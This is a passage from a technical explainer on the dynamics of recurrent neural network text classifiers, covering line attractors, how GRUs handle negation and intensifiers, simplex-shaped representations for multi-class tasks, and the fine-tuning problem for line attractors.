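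The network stores only the total sentiment, not which dish was awesome or even that the word "awesome" occurred, so "The soup was bad, the service was awesome, the coffee was good" leaves it in almost the same state.

The review ends before the sideways push from "good" has faded. In trained networks, pushes that fade can also affect the output. In a GRU trained on Yelp reviews, a sentiment word's initial effect on the output is larger than its lasting effect, and the excess takes about 50 tokens to disappear.

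The example also shows why the time constant has to be long. Suppose a review has "awesome" near the start and "bad" as its last word, 160 tokens later, with only neutral words in between. With the multiplier at 0.999, the first push has shrunk from 2 to 1.70 when "bad" arrives, so the total is 0.70 and the label is positive. If the multiplier were 0.99, the first push would have shrunk to 0.40, so the total would be −0.60 and the label would be negative.

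### Running the linear version

The one-step error of the linearised LSTM is about 10% of the size of the state. It's hard to tell from this how good the approximation is, because one word may move the state by only a few per cent of its size. The error could then be as large as the movement the equations are supposed to predict.

The errors also build up over many tokens, and when Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the linearised network as a classifier, it did much worse than the LSTM. An integrator is especially vulnerable because it stores errors as well as evidence. If the linear equations wrongly moved the state by 0.02 along the line at every token, the error would reach 3.5 over an average review, which is more than the effect of "awesome" on the example's scale.

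Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a linear model directly on the task, and its accuracy was only about 3 percentage points below the LSTM's. The poor result therefore comes from errors in approximating this particular LSTM and does not show that the task needs nonlinear dynamics.

The linearisation therefore gives a good qualitative account of which words push the LSTM's state, in which direction, and how long the effect lasts, but it can't predict the label of a given review by itself. None of the four tests forces the LSTM's state back onto the line after every token and measures how much accuracy remains, which would be a more direct test of the mechanism.

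### One slow mode or several

Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, argue that the attractor in a sentiment classifier has more than one dimension. They trained a GRU with 256 units on IMDB film reviews. Their method does not require fixed points. They recorded the GRU's states on 64 reviews and fitted a single matrix that maps each state to the next without using the words.

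Four of the matrix's eigenvalues had magnitudes above 0.99, with time constants of roughly 10,000, 290, 170 and 170 tokens. Naiman and Azencot split these four modes into two pairs and applied the GRU's readout to each pair separately. On all 64 reviews, one pair gave one label and the other gave the opposite. They interpret the pairs as separate tallies of positive and negative words.

But a one-dimensional line can also produce several slow modes in their analysis. Their equation has no constant term, so the matrix has to map every resting state to itself. If the resting states lie on a straight line that misses the origin, the matrix has to leave the plane through that line and the origin unchanged, which takes two eigenvalues near 1, and a bent line takes more. Four slow modes in the fitted matrix are therefore compatible with one line, though they don't rule out a higher-dimensional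 structure. Maheswaranathan and colleagues avoid the need for these extra eigenvalues by measuring displacements from each fixed point.

Naiman and Azencot also report that their matrix reproduces over 99% of the GRU's labels. This result is weaker than it looks, because the matrix predicts only one step ahead from the GRU's true state, and one more token rarely changes the label. Their relative error of 0.095 for the states is computed from squared distances. Without squaring, it corresponds to about 31%, compared with about 10% for the linearised LSTM. The networks and datasets differ, but these errors are no reason to prefer the single matrix as a description of the dynamics.

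Some thickness does seem to be real. Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, trained one large GRU to imitate any of 20 sentiment classifiers, chosen by an extra input. Ten of the classifiers were trained on twice as much data as the other ten. The imitator's fixed points formed a short, thick tube when it copied the classifiers trained on less data, and a long, thin one when it copied the others. This suggests that more training data brings a classifier's fixed points closer to a true line. The evidence is indirect, since the tubes were found in the imitator and not in the classifiers themselves. It also isn't fully independent of the Yelp LSTM study, because David Sussillo worked on both.

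### How much of the task is counting

On a perfect line attractor, the LSTM would be exactly a bag-of-words classifier. Suppose that the slowest mode has an eigenvalue of 1, that all the other modes have faded by the end of the review, and that each word's push is the same everywhere on the line. Let $w$ be the readout weights and $b$ the output at the starting point. Then the final output is

$$y = b + \sum_t \beta(x_t), \qquad \beta(x) = (w \cdot r_1)\,(\ell_1 \cdot J_{\text{inp}}\,x).$$

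Each word has one fixed weight $\beta(x)$, and the label is the sign of the sum of these weights. A word's weight is how far it moves the hidden state along the slow mode, multiplied by how strongly the readout responds to that mode.

This makes the accuracy of a bag-of-words classifier a useful benchmark for the account. On the Yelp test reviews, Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured 93.37% for bag-of-words and 95.05% for the LSTM. Bag-of-words therefore achieves about 96% of the LSTM's improvement over random guessing, and most of the job is counting positive and negative words. The remaining gap is still worth explaining, since the LSTM makes about a quarter fewer mistakes. (On two smaller datasets of film reviews, bag-of-words did about as well as the LSTM or better.)

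Similar accuracy doesn't prove that two classifiers work the same way, because they could be wrong about different reviews. Here the accuracies support an account that already has direct evidence from the fixed points and eigenvectors. Comparing the two classifiers' labels review by review would have been more informative than comparing their accuracies.

Shuffling the words of a review is another way to measure how much their order matters. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* reports this test on a GRU that scored 95.84% on Yelp reviews. With the words in random order, its accuracy fell by about 4 points, to slightly below that of a bag-of-words model. The GRU therefore needs only word counts for nearly all of its accuracy, and word order adds the last few points. The drop may overstate the value of order, because shuffled text is unlike anything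 the GRU saw in training.

Most of the information lost by counting single words seems to lie in short phrases. Zhang and colleagues tested a linear classifier that counted phrases of up to five words, and it labelled 95.64% of the Yelp test reviews correctly. Their LSTM scored 94.74%, and their classifier that counted only single words scored 92.24%. So a classifier with no hidden state can match a recurrent network on this task if it counts phrases such as "not bad".

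The line attractor can't do that, because it adds up each word's effect separately. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that their gated networks had another mechanism for such pairs, but did not look for it in 2019.

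## How the networks handle negation and emphasis

Niru Maheswaranathan and David Sussillo looked for that mechanism in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. They studied their best network for Yelp reviews, the GRU that lost about 4 points of accuracy when they shuffled the words.

Shuffling the words reduced the accuracy of the LSTM and UGRNN by about as much, but it barely affected the vanilla RNN. The gated networks also gave clearly different outputs for "awesome", "extremely awesome" and "not awesome", while the vanilla RNN's outputs hardly changed. So the gated networks use word order, and a line attractor alone can't explain how. The vanilla RNN scored 92.96%, slightly below bag-of-words, which is consistent with it having learned only to count. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that vanilla RNNs are too hard to train to use word order,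 since in theory they could use the same mechanism as the gated networks.

### How one word changes the effect of the next

The word "not" pushes the GRU's state off the line attractor. The input Jacobian there differs from the one on the line, so the word "bad" coming next moves the state by a different amount than usual. Over the next several words the state falls back to the line, the input Jacobian returns to normal, and the effect of "not" ends.

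A made-up system with two numbers does the same thing. Let $p$ be the position along the line and $m$ the distance off it:

$$p_t = p_{t-1} + (1 + m_{t-1})\,v(x_t), \qquad m_t = 0.8\,m_{t-1} + u(x_t).$$

Here $v(x)$ is a word's valence, with "good" at +1, and $u(x)$ is its sideways push. Let $u$ be −2 for "not", +1 for "extremely" and 0 for every other word. After "not", $m$ is −2, so "good" moves the position by $(1 - 2) \times 1 = -1$. After "extremely", "good" moves it by +2. The negation fades as $m$ returns to zero. With one neutral word in between, as in "not a good", the movement is −0.6. With three neutral words it is about zero, and with nine it is +0.73, most of the way back to the usual +1.

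A linear approximation around a fixed point drops the product of $m$ and $v(x)$, which is why the 2019 analysis could not represent negation.

A change in sensitivity can easily reverse a word's effect in a vanilla RNN, where the input Jacobian is the input weights multiplied by each unit's gain. Suppose "good" changes the output by +3 through one unit and by −2 through another, for a total of +1. If "not" moves the state to where the first unit's gain is half as large and the second's is unchanged, the total becomes $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$. In gated networks, the gates also depend on the state, which gives training more ways to produce such changes.

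### A toy language

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo got the idea from an artificial language with known rules. Its ordinary words have fixed valences, such as "awful" (−2), "bad" (−1), "the" (0), "good" (1) and "awesome" (2). The intensifier "extremely" doubles the valence of the next word, and the negator "not" reverses the valence of the next four. Each review was 50 random words, except that "not" could not appear within four words of another "not", and "extremely" could not directly follow itself.

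Researchers trained a GRU to output the running sentiment total after every word, which gave it much more guidance than a sentiment classifier gets from one label per review. The GRU learned a line attractor for the total. The word "extremely" pushed its state off the line for one step, and "not" pushed it off for four steps.

To test whether the changed input Jacobian explained the changed valences, they computed the Jacobian at the state just after a modifier, $h^{\text{mod}}$, and used it to predict the next word's effect on the output. On average, the predicted effect was about 92% as large as the true effect.

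The recurrent Jacobian on the line explained how long each effect lasted. The push from "extremely" mostly entered one very fast mode, and the push from "not" entered an oscillating pair. A plausible reason for the oscillation is that "not" has to act at full strength for four words and then stop, which a plain exponential decay can't do. Removing the part of $h^{\text{mod}}$ in the fast mode stopped "extremely" from affecting the word "bad", and removing the part in the oscillating pair did the same for "not".

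### Finding modifiers in real reviews

Nobody had labelled the modifiers in the Yelp reviews, so the search needed a measure that worked for any word. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo started the GRU at a point $h^*$ on the line, gave it one word, and calculated how much the input Jacobian had changed:

$$\Delta J = J_{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) - J_{\text{inp}}(h^*), \qquad h^{\text{mod}} = F(h^*, x^{\text{mod}}).$$

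They summarised $\Delta J$ by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ranked the 10,000 most common words by this norm. Most words had a small norm and a few had a very large one. They counted every word with a norm above 0.1 as a modifier. The threshold was arbitrary, but they report that the results didn't depend much on it.

The list included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", which the method found without any grammatical knowledge. It also included "two", "zero", "worst" and "poisoning", which are less obvious, though "zero" makes sense in reviews that mention "zero stars". The ranking used the same $h^*$ throughout, so it doesn't show whether "not" works equally well in a review that is already very positive.

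The norm measures how much a word changes later processing, but not in what way. For that they drew a *barcode* for each modifier. They took 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words, and calculated for each word $x$

$$\text{barcode}(x) = w^\top \Delta J\, x,$$

where $w$ is the readout weights. This is how much the modifier changes the word's immediate effect on the output. In the toy language, "good" is worth +1 and "not good" −1, so the barcode of "not" has the value −2 at "good".

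In the GRU, the barcode of "the" was close to zero everywhere. "Extremely" made positive words more positive and negative words more negative. "Not" had the opposite effect on both groups, and the effect was strong on negative words. Because the barcode uses the readout weights, it includes pushes that fade within a few dozen tokens, so it may not match a modifier's effect on the final label. (Using the left eigenvector of the slowest mode instead would isolate the lasting part.)

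### The modifier subspace

To see how many directions the modifiers use, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo collected the states just after each modifier, removed the direction of the line attractor, and ran principal components analysis on what remained. Two components accounted for 96.2% of the variance. They call the plane of these components the *modifier subspace*. Negators pushed the state towards one side of this plane and intensifiers towards the other.

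The components differ mainly in speed. The faster one decays with a mean time constant of 2.6 tokens and the slower one with 4.3, so about 2% of the faster component and 10% of the slower one remain after 10 tokens. This suggests that a modifier's effect is shorter-lived, contrary to Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's conclusion that it lasts for tens of tokens. In their plots, the state also returned to the line 5 to 10 steps after "not" and "extremely", which is about as far as negation usually reaches in a sentence.

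The two components have similar barcodes but differ for some words. "Stars" has a large value on the faster component and almost none on the slower one. "Zero" and "five" push the state only along the faster component, so they change the effect of "stars" when it comes right after them, and little else.

The best evidence that the GRU uses this subspace comes from removing it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo projected the state out of the subspace (here a three-dimensional version) after every token. The GRU's outputs for "This movie is awesome", "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" became nearly the same, while valence words without modifiers still had their normal effect. Over the whole test set, accuracy fell by about as much as it did after shuffling, which suggests that almost everything the GRU gets from word order depends on these three dimensions.

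Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had a negligible effect, but this is a weak control because a random subspace of a large state space contains very little of the activity. Removing three directions with as much variance as the modifier subspace would have been a stronger control. Still, the network could count after the modifier subspace was removed, so it is unlikely that the projection simply broke the network.

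Naiman and Azencot found some independent support in their GRU trained on IMDB film reviews. On reviews containing "not bad" or "not good", one eigenvector of their fitted matrix, separate from the four slow ones, responded to phrases such as "not bad", "terribly wrong" and "quite ok". They illustrated this with examples and did not test the effect of removing the component.

### Beginnings and ends of reviews

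Training also sets the GRU's initial state, which lies far from the line attractor. Its barcode resembles that of "extremely", so the GRU gives extra weight to the first words of every review. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the initial state's component in the modifier subspace, accuracy fell by 0.23 percentage points on the training set and 0.17 points (68 reviews) on the test set. Removing its component in a random plane did not change accuracy.

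The last words in the input also get extra weight because the temporary part of their effect on the output has no time to fade. Two modes, with time constants of about 20 and 7 tokens, produce most of this temporary part. The extra weight does not require a change in the input Jacobian, so the linearised equations already include it.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 50 blank tokens to the end of each review to remove the emphasis on its final words. Test accuracy fell by 0.05 points, which is only 20 reviews and could easily be chance. Training accuracy fell by 0.2 points, or about 1,000 reviews. That is less likely to be chance, but almost any disturbance might slightly lower accuracy on data that the network has fitted. The evidence for emphasis at the beginning is stronger than for emphasis at the end, and neither has much effect on accuracy.

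### The mechanism as an equation

In the two-number system above, the effect of a word changed in proportion to $m$. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted the same kind of rule to the GRU:

$$J_{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) \approx J_{\text{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \bigl[(h^{\text{mod}} - h^*) \cdot m^p\bigr]\, A^p.$$

Each $m^p$ is a direction in state space, and each $A^p$ is a fixed matrix with the same shape as the input Jacobian. The number in square brackets is how far the state has moved in that direction, which determines how much of $A^p$ to add. The model is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in the state for a fixed input and linear in the input for a fixed state.

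A Taylor expansion of the input Jacobian in the state would have a similar form, but with one matrix for every unit. Here, one term captures 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian across the modifier words, two capture 96% and three capture 98%.

The equation also explains why negators and intensifiers can share a subspace. Pushing the state in the opposite direction changes the sign of the bracket, which turns an increase in sensitivity into a decrease. The effect fades as the state returns to the line, because the bracket shrinks to zero.

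Transformers don't carry a single state from word to word, and they seem to handle negation differently. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Attention moves information about "not" to the position of the negated word, and middle layers then build a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". The same layers suppress the negated concept, but this matters less. The GRU doesn't need a representation of "not bad", because "bad" moves the tally by a different amount when it follows "not".

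### Adding modifiers to a word count

If this account is right, a bag-of-words classifier with modifiers should do nearly as well as the GRU. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built several such classifiers with 400 modifier words. In the simplest, a modifier $s$ tokens back changes a word's weight from $\beta(x)$ to

$$\beta(x)\,\bigl(1 + \alpha\, e^{-s/\tau}\bigr).$$

Each modifier has its own strength $\alpha$, negative for a negator, and its own time constant $\tau$. This adds only 800 numbers to a classifier with about 90,000 word weights. A stronger version replaces the $\beta(x)$ in the modified part with separately learned weights, so "not" can affect "bad" more than "good". (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo use three sets of these weights to match the three bilinear terms, but all three have the same multipliers in the published formula, so they act as one set.) The strongest version also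 treats the beginning and end of the review as modifiers.

The table gives test accuracies, with the share of the GRU's 2.27-point lead over bag-of-words that each classifier recovers on Yelp.

| Classifier | Yelp | Share of GRU's lead | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 93.57% | 0% | 89.47% |
| With beginning and end only | 93.99% | 19% | 89.57% |
| With modifiers that rescale ordinary weights | 94.76% | 52% | 89.90% |
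| With modifiers that have their own weights | 95.40% | 81% | 90.68% |
| With modifiers, beginning and end, all with their own weights | 95.63% | 91% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 100% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 65% | 91.59% |

On Yelp the strongest classifier recovers about 91% of the lead ($2.06/2.27$) and beats the LSTM. Adding beginning and end effects to a classifier that already has modifiers gains 0.23 points, close to the 0.22 points that the GRU lost in total when Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed both. The numbers are so small that the agreement may be partly luck.

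The IMDB results are harder to interpret. The strongest classifier beats the GRU by about 1.1 points, but the GRU is barely better than bag-of-words, so the classifier had almost no lead to recover. The LSTM is 0.84 points ahead of the strongest classifier. In the 2019 study an LSTM scored only 86.93% on IMDB, so differences in training can matter more than the effects being measured.

High accuracy doesn't show that a classifier works like the GRU. Zhang and colleagues' phrase-counting classifier did equally well on Yelp, and it has nothing resembling a decaying modifier. The removal experiment is better evidence for how the GRU works. The augmented classifiers show that the mechanism's effect is large enough to account for most of the GRU's lead on Yelp.

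### Why the 2019 analysis missed it

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo repeated their main analyses on an LSTM and found the same kind of modifier subspace. This LSTM and the one in the 2019 study have the same Yelp accuracy, 95.05%, so they are probably the same network. If so, the LSTM in the 2019 study already had this subspace.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues had plotted the states on the top two principal components, and the pushes from modifiers lie outside them. This is expected, since most words aren't modifiers and the pushes fade within about ten tokens, so the state is near the line at most steps and the pushes add little variance. The removal experiment shows that directions with little variance can still matter.

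The same thing happens in much simpler networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small feedforward network trained to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network got both right on every held-out example. But in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the top components shows clear clusters for the easy property and almost nothing for the hard one.

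A recurrent network's output can depend on directions in which its activity varies little. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to produce a rotating signal. When the readout weights started small, the top two principal components of the activity reconstructed the output almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$). When the weights started large, the top two captured almost none of it ($R^2 = 0.005$), and a good reconstruction took eight. The sentiment networks are a favourable case for analysis using the top components, because their readout weights line up with the direction of greatest variance.

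*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a more extreme gap between variance and importance in the language model GPT-2. After the third block of layers, 2 of the model's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance. Keeping only the top 8, which held about 95%, gave a perplexity of 3,441, meaning the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3,441 equally likely next tokens.

Principal components analysis is still useful. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used it to find the modifier subspace, after using the input Jacobian to choose the states. Applying it to states from whole reviews mostly revealed the line attractor, so they applied it to states just after modifiers, with the component along the line removed, and found the plane that handles "not" and "extremely".

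## Classifiers with more than two classes

A classifier with two labels can keep its tally on a line, because one number can measure how far the evidence favours one label over the other. In *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) studied tasks with more labels, training LSTMs, GRUs and UGRNNs to sort articles by topic, predict star ratings and tag comments with emotions. These networks also kept running tallies on sets of slow points, but the shape and dimension of the set depended on how the labels were related.

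### One number fewer than the classes

For three topics, the obvious design is three separate tallies, which would need three dimensions. The trained networks used two. The reason is the softmax function, which turns the readout's scores $y_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}.$$

Adding the same number to every score multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. For example, the scores (5, 2, 1) and (4, 1, 0) give the same probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter, and $N$ scores have $N-1$ independent differences.

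This also explains the shape. The most one-sided texts contain evidence for a single class, so there is one extreme per class, and all other texts fall between these extremes. Once the direction shared by all the scores is removed, the extremes are the corners of a *simplex*, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

Aitken and colleagues first tested this on a toy language with one evidence word per class and one neutral word. A phrase's label was the class whose evidence word occurred most often. With three classes, two principal components explained over 97% of the variance in the hidden states, which filled an equilateral triangle. The readout vectors (the rows of the readout matrix, one per class) pointed at the corners. Each evidence word moved the state towards its own corner by about the same amount wherever the state was, and the neutral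 word barely moved it. In tests with $N$ classes, for $N$ up to 10, $N-1$ dimensions explained over 95% of the variance.

Networks trained on real text formed less symmetric versions of the same shapes. Those trained on three topics from AG News, a collection of news articles, formed a triangle, and GRUs and LSTMs trained on all four topics formed a tetrahedron. The UGRNN always seemed to learn a square instead. Results on subsets of DBPedia, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts, matched the simplex account.

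With zero input, the slow points near the states that the three-topic networks visited formed a filled triangle. At these points, exactly two modes had time constants comparable to the length of an article, and both lay in the plane of the triangle. The other modes decayed within a few tokens. The four-topic networks had three slow modes.

The slow modes are better evidence for a tally than the readout vectors are. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that the class averages and readout vectors of deep networks converge to a common simplex late in training, so readout vectors that point at corners are not unique to recurrent networks. The slow points between the corners allow a recurrent network to hold a partial tally while it processes its input.

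### Predicting the dimension from word counts

Aitken and colleagues found they could predict the dimension from the training texts alone. They counted how often each word appeared in each class and applied a singular value decomposition to the table of counts. This breaks the table into simple patterns and gives each a size, called its singular value. The predicted dimension is the number of patterns needed to reproduce most of the table.

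Here is an example with invented counts:

| Word | Sports | Business | World | After subtracting the row's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| football | 70 | 10 | 10 | (40, −20, −20) |
| shares | 10 | 70 | 10 | (−20, 40, −20) |
| troops | 10 | 10 | 70 | (−20, −20, 40) |
| the | 500 | 500 | 500 | (0, 0, 0) |

Subtracting the average removes the part of a word's contribution that is the same for every class, which has no effect on the softmax output. Aitken and colleagues don't describe this step explicitly, but without it common words like "the" would add a third large pattern. The first three rows on the right add up to zero, so they lie in a plane. The singular values are 60, 60 and 0, so we expect two equally important dimensions. Any two of these rows are 120 degrees apart, as are any two readout vectors of the toy network.

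An article that contains "football" twice and "shares" once has totals of 60 for sports, 0 for business and −60 for world news.

When the classes are unrelated topics, this method adds little to the argument from the softmax, because the subtraction already limits the dimension to at most $N-1$. It is more useful when the classes are related and the dimension could be lower.

### Star ratings

Networks trained to classify Yelp reviews by star rating, from one to five, used two dimensions. Five classes could need up to four dimensions, or only one if the network kept a finer version of the sentiment tally. The two-dimensional plane contained over 98% of the variance, and the networks had two slow modes, both almost entirely within it.

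Another invented table shows where the second dimension comes from:

| Word | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horrible | 24 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| bad | 26 | 27 | 24 | 17 | 6 |
| okay | 10 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| good | 6 | 17 | 24 | 27 | 26 |
| amazing | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 24 |

If we subtract each row's average, every row becomes a weighted sum of two patterns. One is $(-2, -1, 0, 1, 2)$, which rises with the rating, and the other is $(2, -1, -2, -1, 2)$, which is high at both extremes. "Amazing" is 5 times the first plus 2 times the second, "good" is 5 times the first minus 2 times the second, and "okay" is −5 times the second. The resulting matrix has two nonzero singular values, about 32 and 24. In the real review data, two patterns explained over 95% of the variance.

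Aitken and colleagues say the two dimensions roughly correspond to sentiment and intensity. They then built a toy language in which each word had a score for both. "Bad" scored $(-1, -\tfrac12)$ and "awful" $(-2, 1)$. Two uses of "bad" add up to $(-2, -1)$, which gets two stars under their rule, while a single "awful" gets one star. Sentiment alone would give both reviews the same score. Networks trained on this language resembled those trained on real reviews. An earlier toy language with only sentiment scores was a worse match. The states of networks trained on it moved along a bent curve, and the effect of a word depended strongly on the current state.

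### Labels that can occur together

The softmax argument fails when a text can have several labels at once, because the network then makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label and needs $N$ numbers for $N$ labels. Each decision has its own line, and lines at right angles to one another span a square, a cube or a higher-dimensional hypercube.

In a toy language with two independent labels, the slow points formed a square, and words for different labels pushed the state in perpendicular directions. Three labels gave a cube, which represents eight label combinations in three dimensions. A topic classifier with eight classes should need seven dimensions.

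The evidence from real text is weaker. Aitken and colleagues used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments tagged with emotions. They resampled the comments so that all four combinations of the labels "admiration" and "approval" were equally common, and a GRU trained on them learned a two-dimensional set of slow points with two slow modes. When they added "annoyance", the slow points remained largely two-dimensional. They suspect that this is because few comments have more than one label. That is plausible, but the cube still has support only from the toy language. The comments average 16 words, so this is an easy test of memory.

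### How regularisation changes the shape

The dimension also depends on regularisation, here a penalty on the squared size of the weights. As Aitken and colleagues increased the penalty on star-rating networks, accuracy usually fell gradually, with sharp drops at a few values. The plane collapsed to a line at the first drop, with a section of the line for each of the five ratings. The line collapsed to a point at the second. No mode in the networks with a point lasted as long as a review, and Aitken and colleagues could not explain how these networks still did better than chance.

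Networks trained with weaker penalties had more than two dimensions. They beat bag-of-words models and lost accuracy on shuffled reviews, so the extra dimensions probably handle context, as the modifier subspace does in the two-class case. Their top two components still nearly separated the ratings.

So the word counts give the right dimension for star ratings only within one range of penalties. This weakens the claim that the dataset determines the dimension, although the toy topic classifiers kept their simplex over a wide range of penalties.

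The word counts also help explain what happens when a simplex collapses. With a strong penalty, the tetrahedron for four news topics flattened into a square, which leaves three possible ways to pair the topics at opposite corners. Aitken and colleagues trained 30 such networks, 10 for each architecture. Sports was opposite business in 26 and opposite science and technology in the other four, but never opposite world news. In a bag-of-words model, the weights for sports had a correlation of −0.81 with those for business and −0.61 with those for science and technology. The other pairs were only weakly correlated. The networks therefore put the topics with the most opposed vocabularies furthest apart, far too consistently for this to be chance.

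### Commands to a voice assistant

The networks trained on the real datasets above all had at most three main dimensions, so the prediction is worth testing on more classes. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained small networks on SNIPS, a set of commands to a voice assistant. Each command has one of seven intents, such as playing music or rating a book, and the intents are about equally common.

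A simplex would have six dimensions. The networks often used fewer without losing accuracy, and the number varied with the type of network and the sizes of its layers. The final states did form seven clusters, each closely aligned with its own readout vector. But a search from over 25,000 states, with $q$ below $10^{-8}$, found only a few separate fixed points:

| Network | Units | Attractors | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
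|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla RNN | 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With seven intents and at most five attractors, some intents have no attractor of their own. The network can still classify them because it reads out the state immediately after the last word, so the state doesn't need to have settled. The network also has little need to keep a tally, since commands like "Play twenties on Groove Shark" are short and the first word can be enough to identify the intent. It may need only a few discrete memories, as in the three-bit memory network.

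Some of the difference may come from the search for fixed points, though. A minimisation that starts on a triangle of slowly drifting states could move along it to a few true fixed points, much as a strict tolerance reduced the moving-average network's sheet of slow points to two. The 16-unit GRU has the fixed points expected from such a triangle, with an attractor at each corner, a saddle on each side and a point with two unstable directions in the middle. Aitken and colleagues found that the slowest points of their AG News triangle were also near its corners. The time constants at the fixed points would help to settle this by showing whether a state drifts to a corner in 10 steps or 1,000, but the published table doesn't include them.

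*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), by the same three researchers, adds ATIS, a set of requests for airline information in which about 74% of the examples have the intent "flight". They analysed the 16 intents that occur in both the training and test data. A GRU with 64 units labelled 93.7% of the test requests correctly, and its states needed 9 dimensions to reach 95% of the variance, compared with the 15 dimensions of a simplex with 16 vertices. This is weak evidence that the rare intents share dimensions, because 71% of the test requests are about flights and rare intents add little variance wherever their states lie.

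Common intents formed separate clusters, while most of the rare ones merged into one dense region. This fits *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022), which describes convergence to a simplex as a property of training on balanced data. The GRU had only six training examples of requests about meals, and it misclassified all six in the test set.

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues distinguish two reasons a network may fail to recognise an intent. The intent's final states may not form a distinct cluster, or its readout vector may point away from them. Requests about flight numbers formed a reasonably distinct cluster, but the cosine between its centre and the readout vector was only 0.57, and the network recognised just 25% of these requests. The cluster for aircraft requests overlapped its neighbours, but the cosine was 0.91 and the network recognised 67%. The test set has only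 eight flight-number requests and nine aircraft requests, so the percentages are rough. The ATIS study reports no fixed points, so it is unclear whether the rare intents lack attractors or just have badly placed readouts.

### Translation needs more than a tally

A tally discards word order, which translation requires. In *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied networks in which an encoder reads one sequence and a decoder writes another. In their simplest task, the network replaces each input symbol with a fixed output symbol, so B, A, C becomes 2, 1, 3.

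In the simplest version, the decoder receives only the encoder's final state, so that state has to distinguish all $3^{15}$, or about 14 million, possible inputs of 15 symbols drawn from a set of three. A tally of the three symbols could take only 136 values, too few to tell the inputs apart. The trained encoder's states formed a tree instead of a simplex, with a new branch for each symbol it read.

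The second version adds *attention*. At each output step, the decoder takes a weighted average of all the encoder's states, with the largest weights on the states that have the largest dot product with its own. Aitken and colleagues split each encoder state into three parts:

$$h_t = \mu_t + \chi_x + \Delta h_t.$$

The first part, $\mu_t$, is the average state at step $t$ over many inputs. The second, $\chi_x$, is the average remaining effect of the current symbol $x$. The remainder, $\Delta h_t$, was negligible on this task.

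The first part acts as a clock. In both the encoder and the decoder, it moved around an approximate circle. The encoder's and decoder's versions were most closely aligned at matching steps, so the decoder attended to the right position. When the encoder ran with zero input, its states stayed within about 7% of this path. The useful zero-input dynamics are therefore a steady movement, so a search for slow points would miss the mechanism.

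The simplex also appears in the second part. The vectors $\chi_x$ pointed at its corners, and each aligned with the readout vector of the correct translation. Here the network uses the simplex to map inputs to their translations and does not accumulate evidence on it.

This account explains less of what happens in real translation. On a harder artificial task with commands like "run twice", subtracting the clock removed 90% of the variance among the encoder's states for a given word. For English-to-French translation it removed only 8%, and no single pairing of the parts dominated the attention scores.

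## How exact a line attractor has to be

A true line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 at every point, and nothing in training forces the eigenvalue to be exactly 1. Almost any change to the weights moves it and breaks the line, usually into a few isolated fixed points. Sometimes no fixed points remain. For example, if the one-number integrator $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$ gains a constant of 0.001 per step, its total rises slowly from any starting value, even with no input. The line attractors in trained networks are therefore approximate.

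### The fine-tuning problem

Neuroscientists encountered this problem in models of the circuit that holds the eyes still. A single neuron's activity decays to its resting level within a fraction of a second, but the eyes can hold a position for many seconds. In Seung's 1996 model, the neurons excite one another just strongly enough to cancel this decay.

One equation shows how precise the cancellation has to be. Let $r$ be the activity, $w$ the strength of the feedback and $\tau_f$ the time constant of the feedback:

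$$\tau_f \frac{dr}{dt} = -r + w r.$$

The activity decays with a time constant of $\tau_f/(1-w)$, where $w$ is the feedback strength and $\tau_f$ is the time constant of the feedback. If $\tau_f$ is 0.1 seconds, a 10-second memory requires $w = 0.99$, and $w = 0.9$ gives only one second. If $\tau_f$ is 0.005 seconds, a 10-second memory requires $w = 0.9995$. Seung, Lee and colleagues (2000), in *Stability of the memory of eye position in a recurrent network*, found the same dependence in a more realistic model, where slower synapses made mistuning less harmful. Even after tuning, their model had only a one-dimensional set of states with very small drift, which they called an approximation to a continuous attractor.

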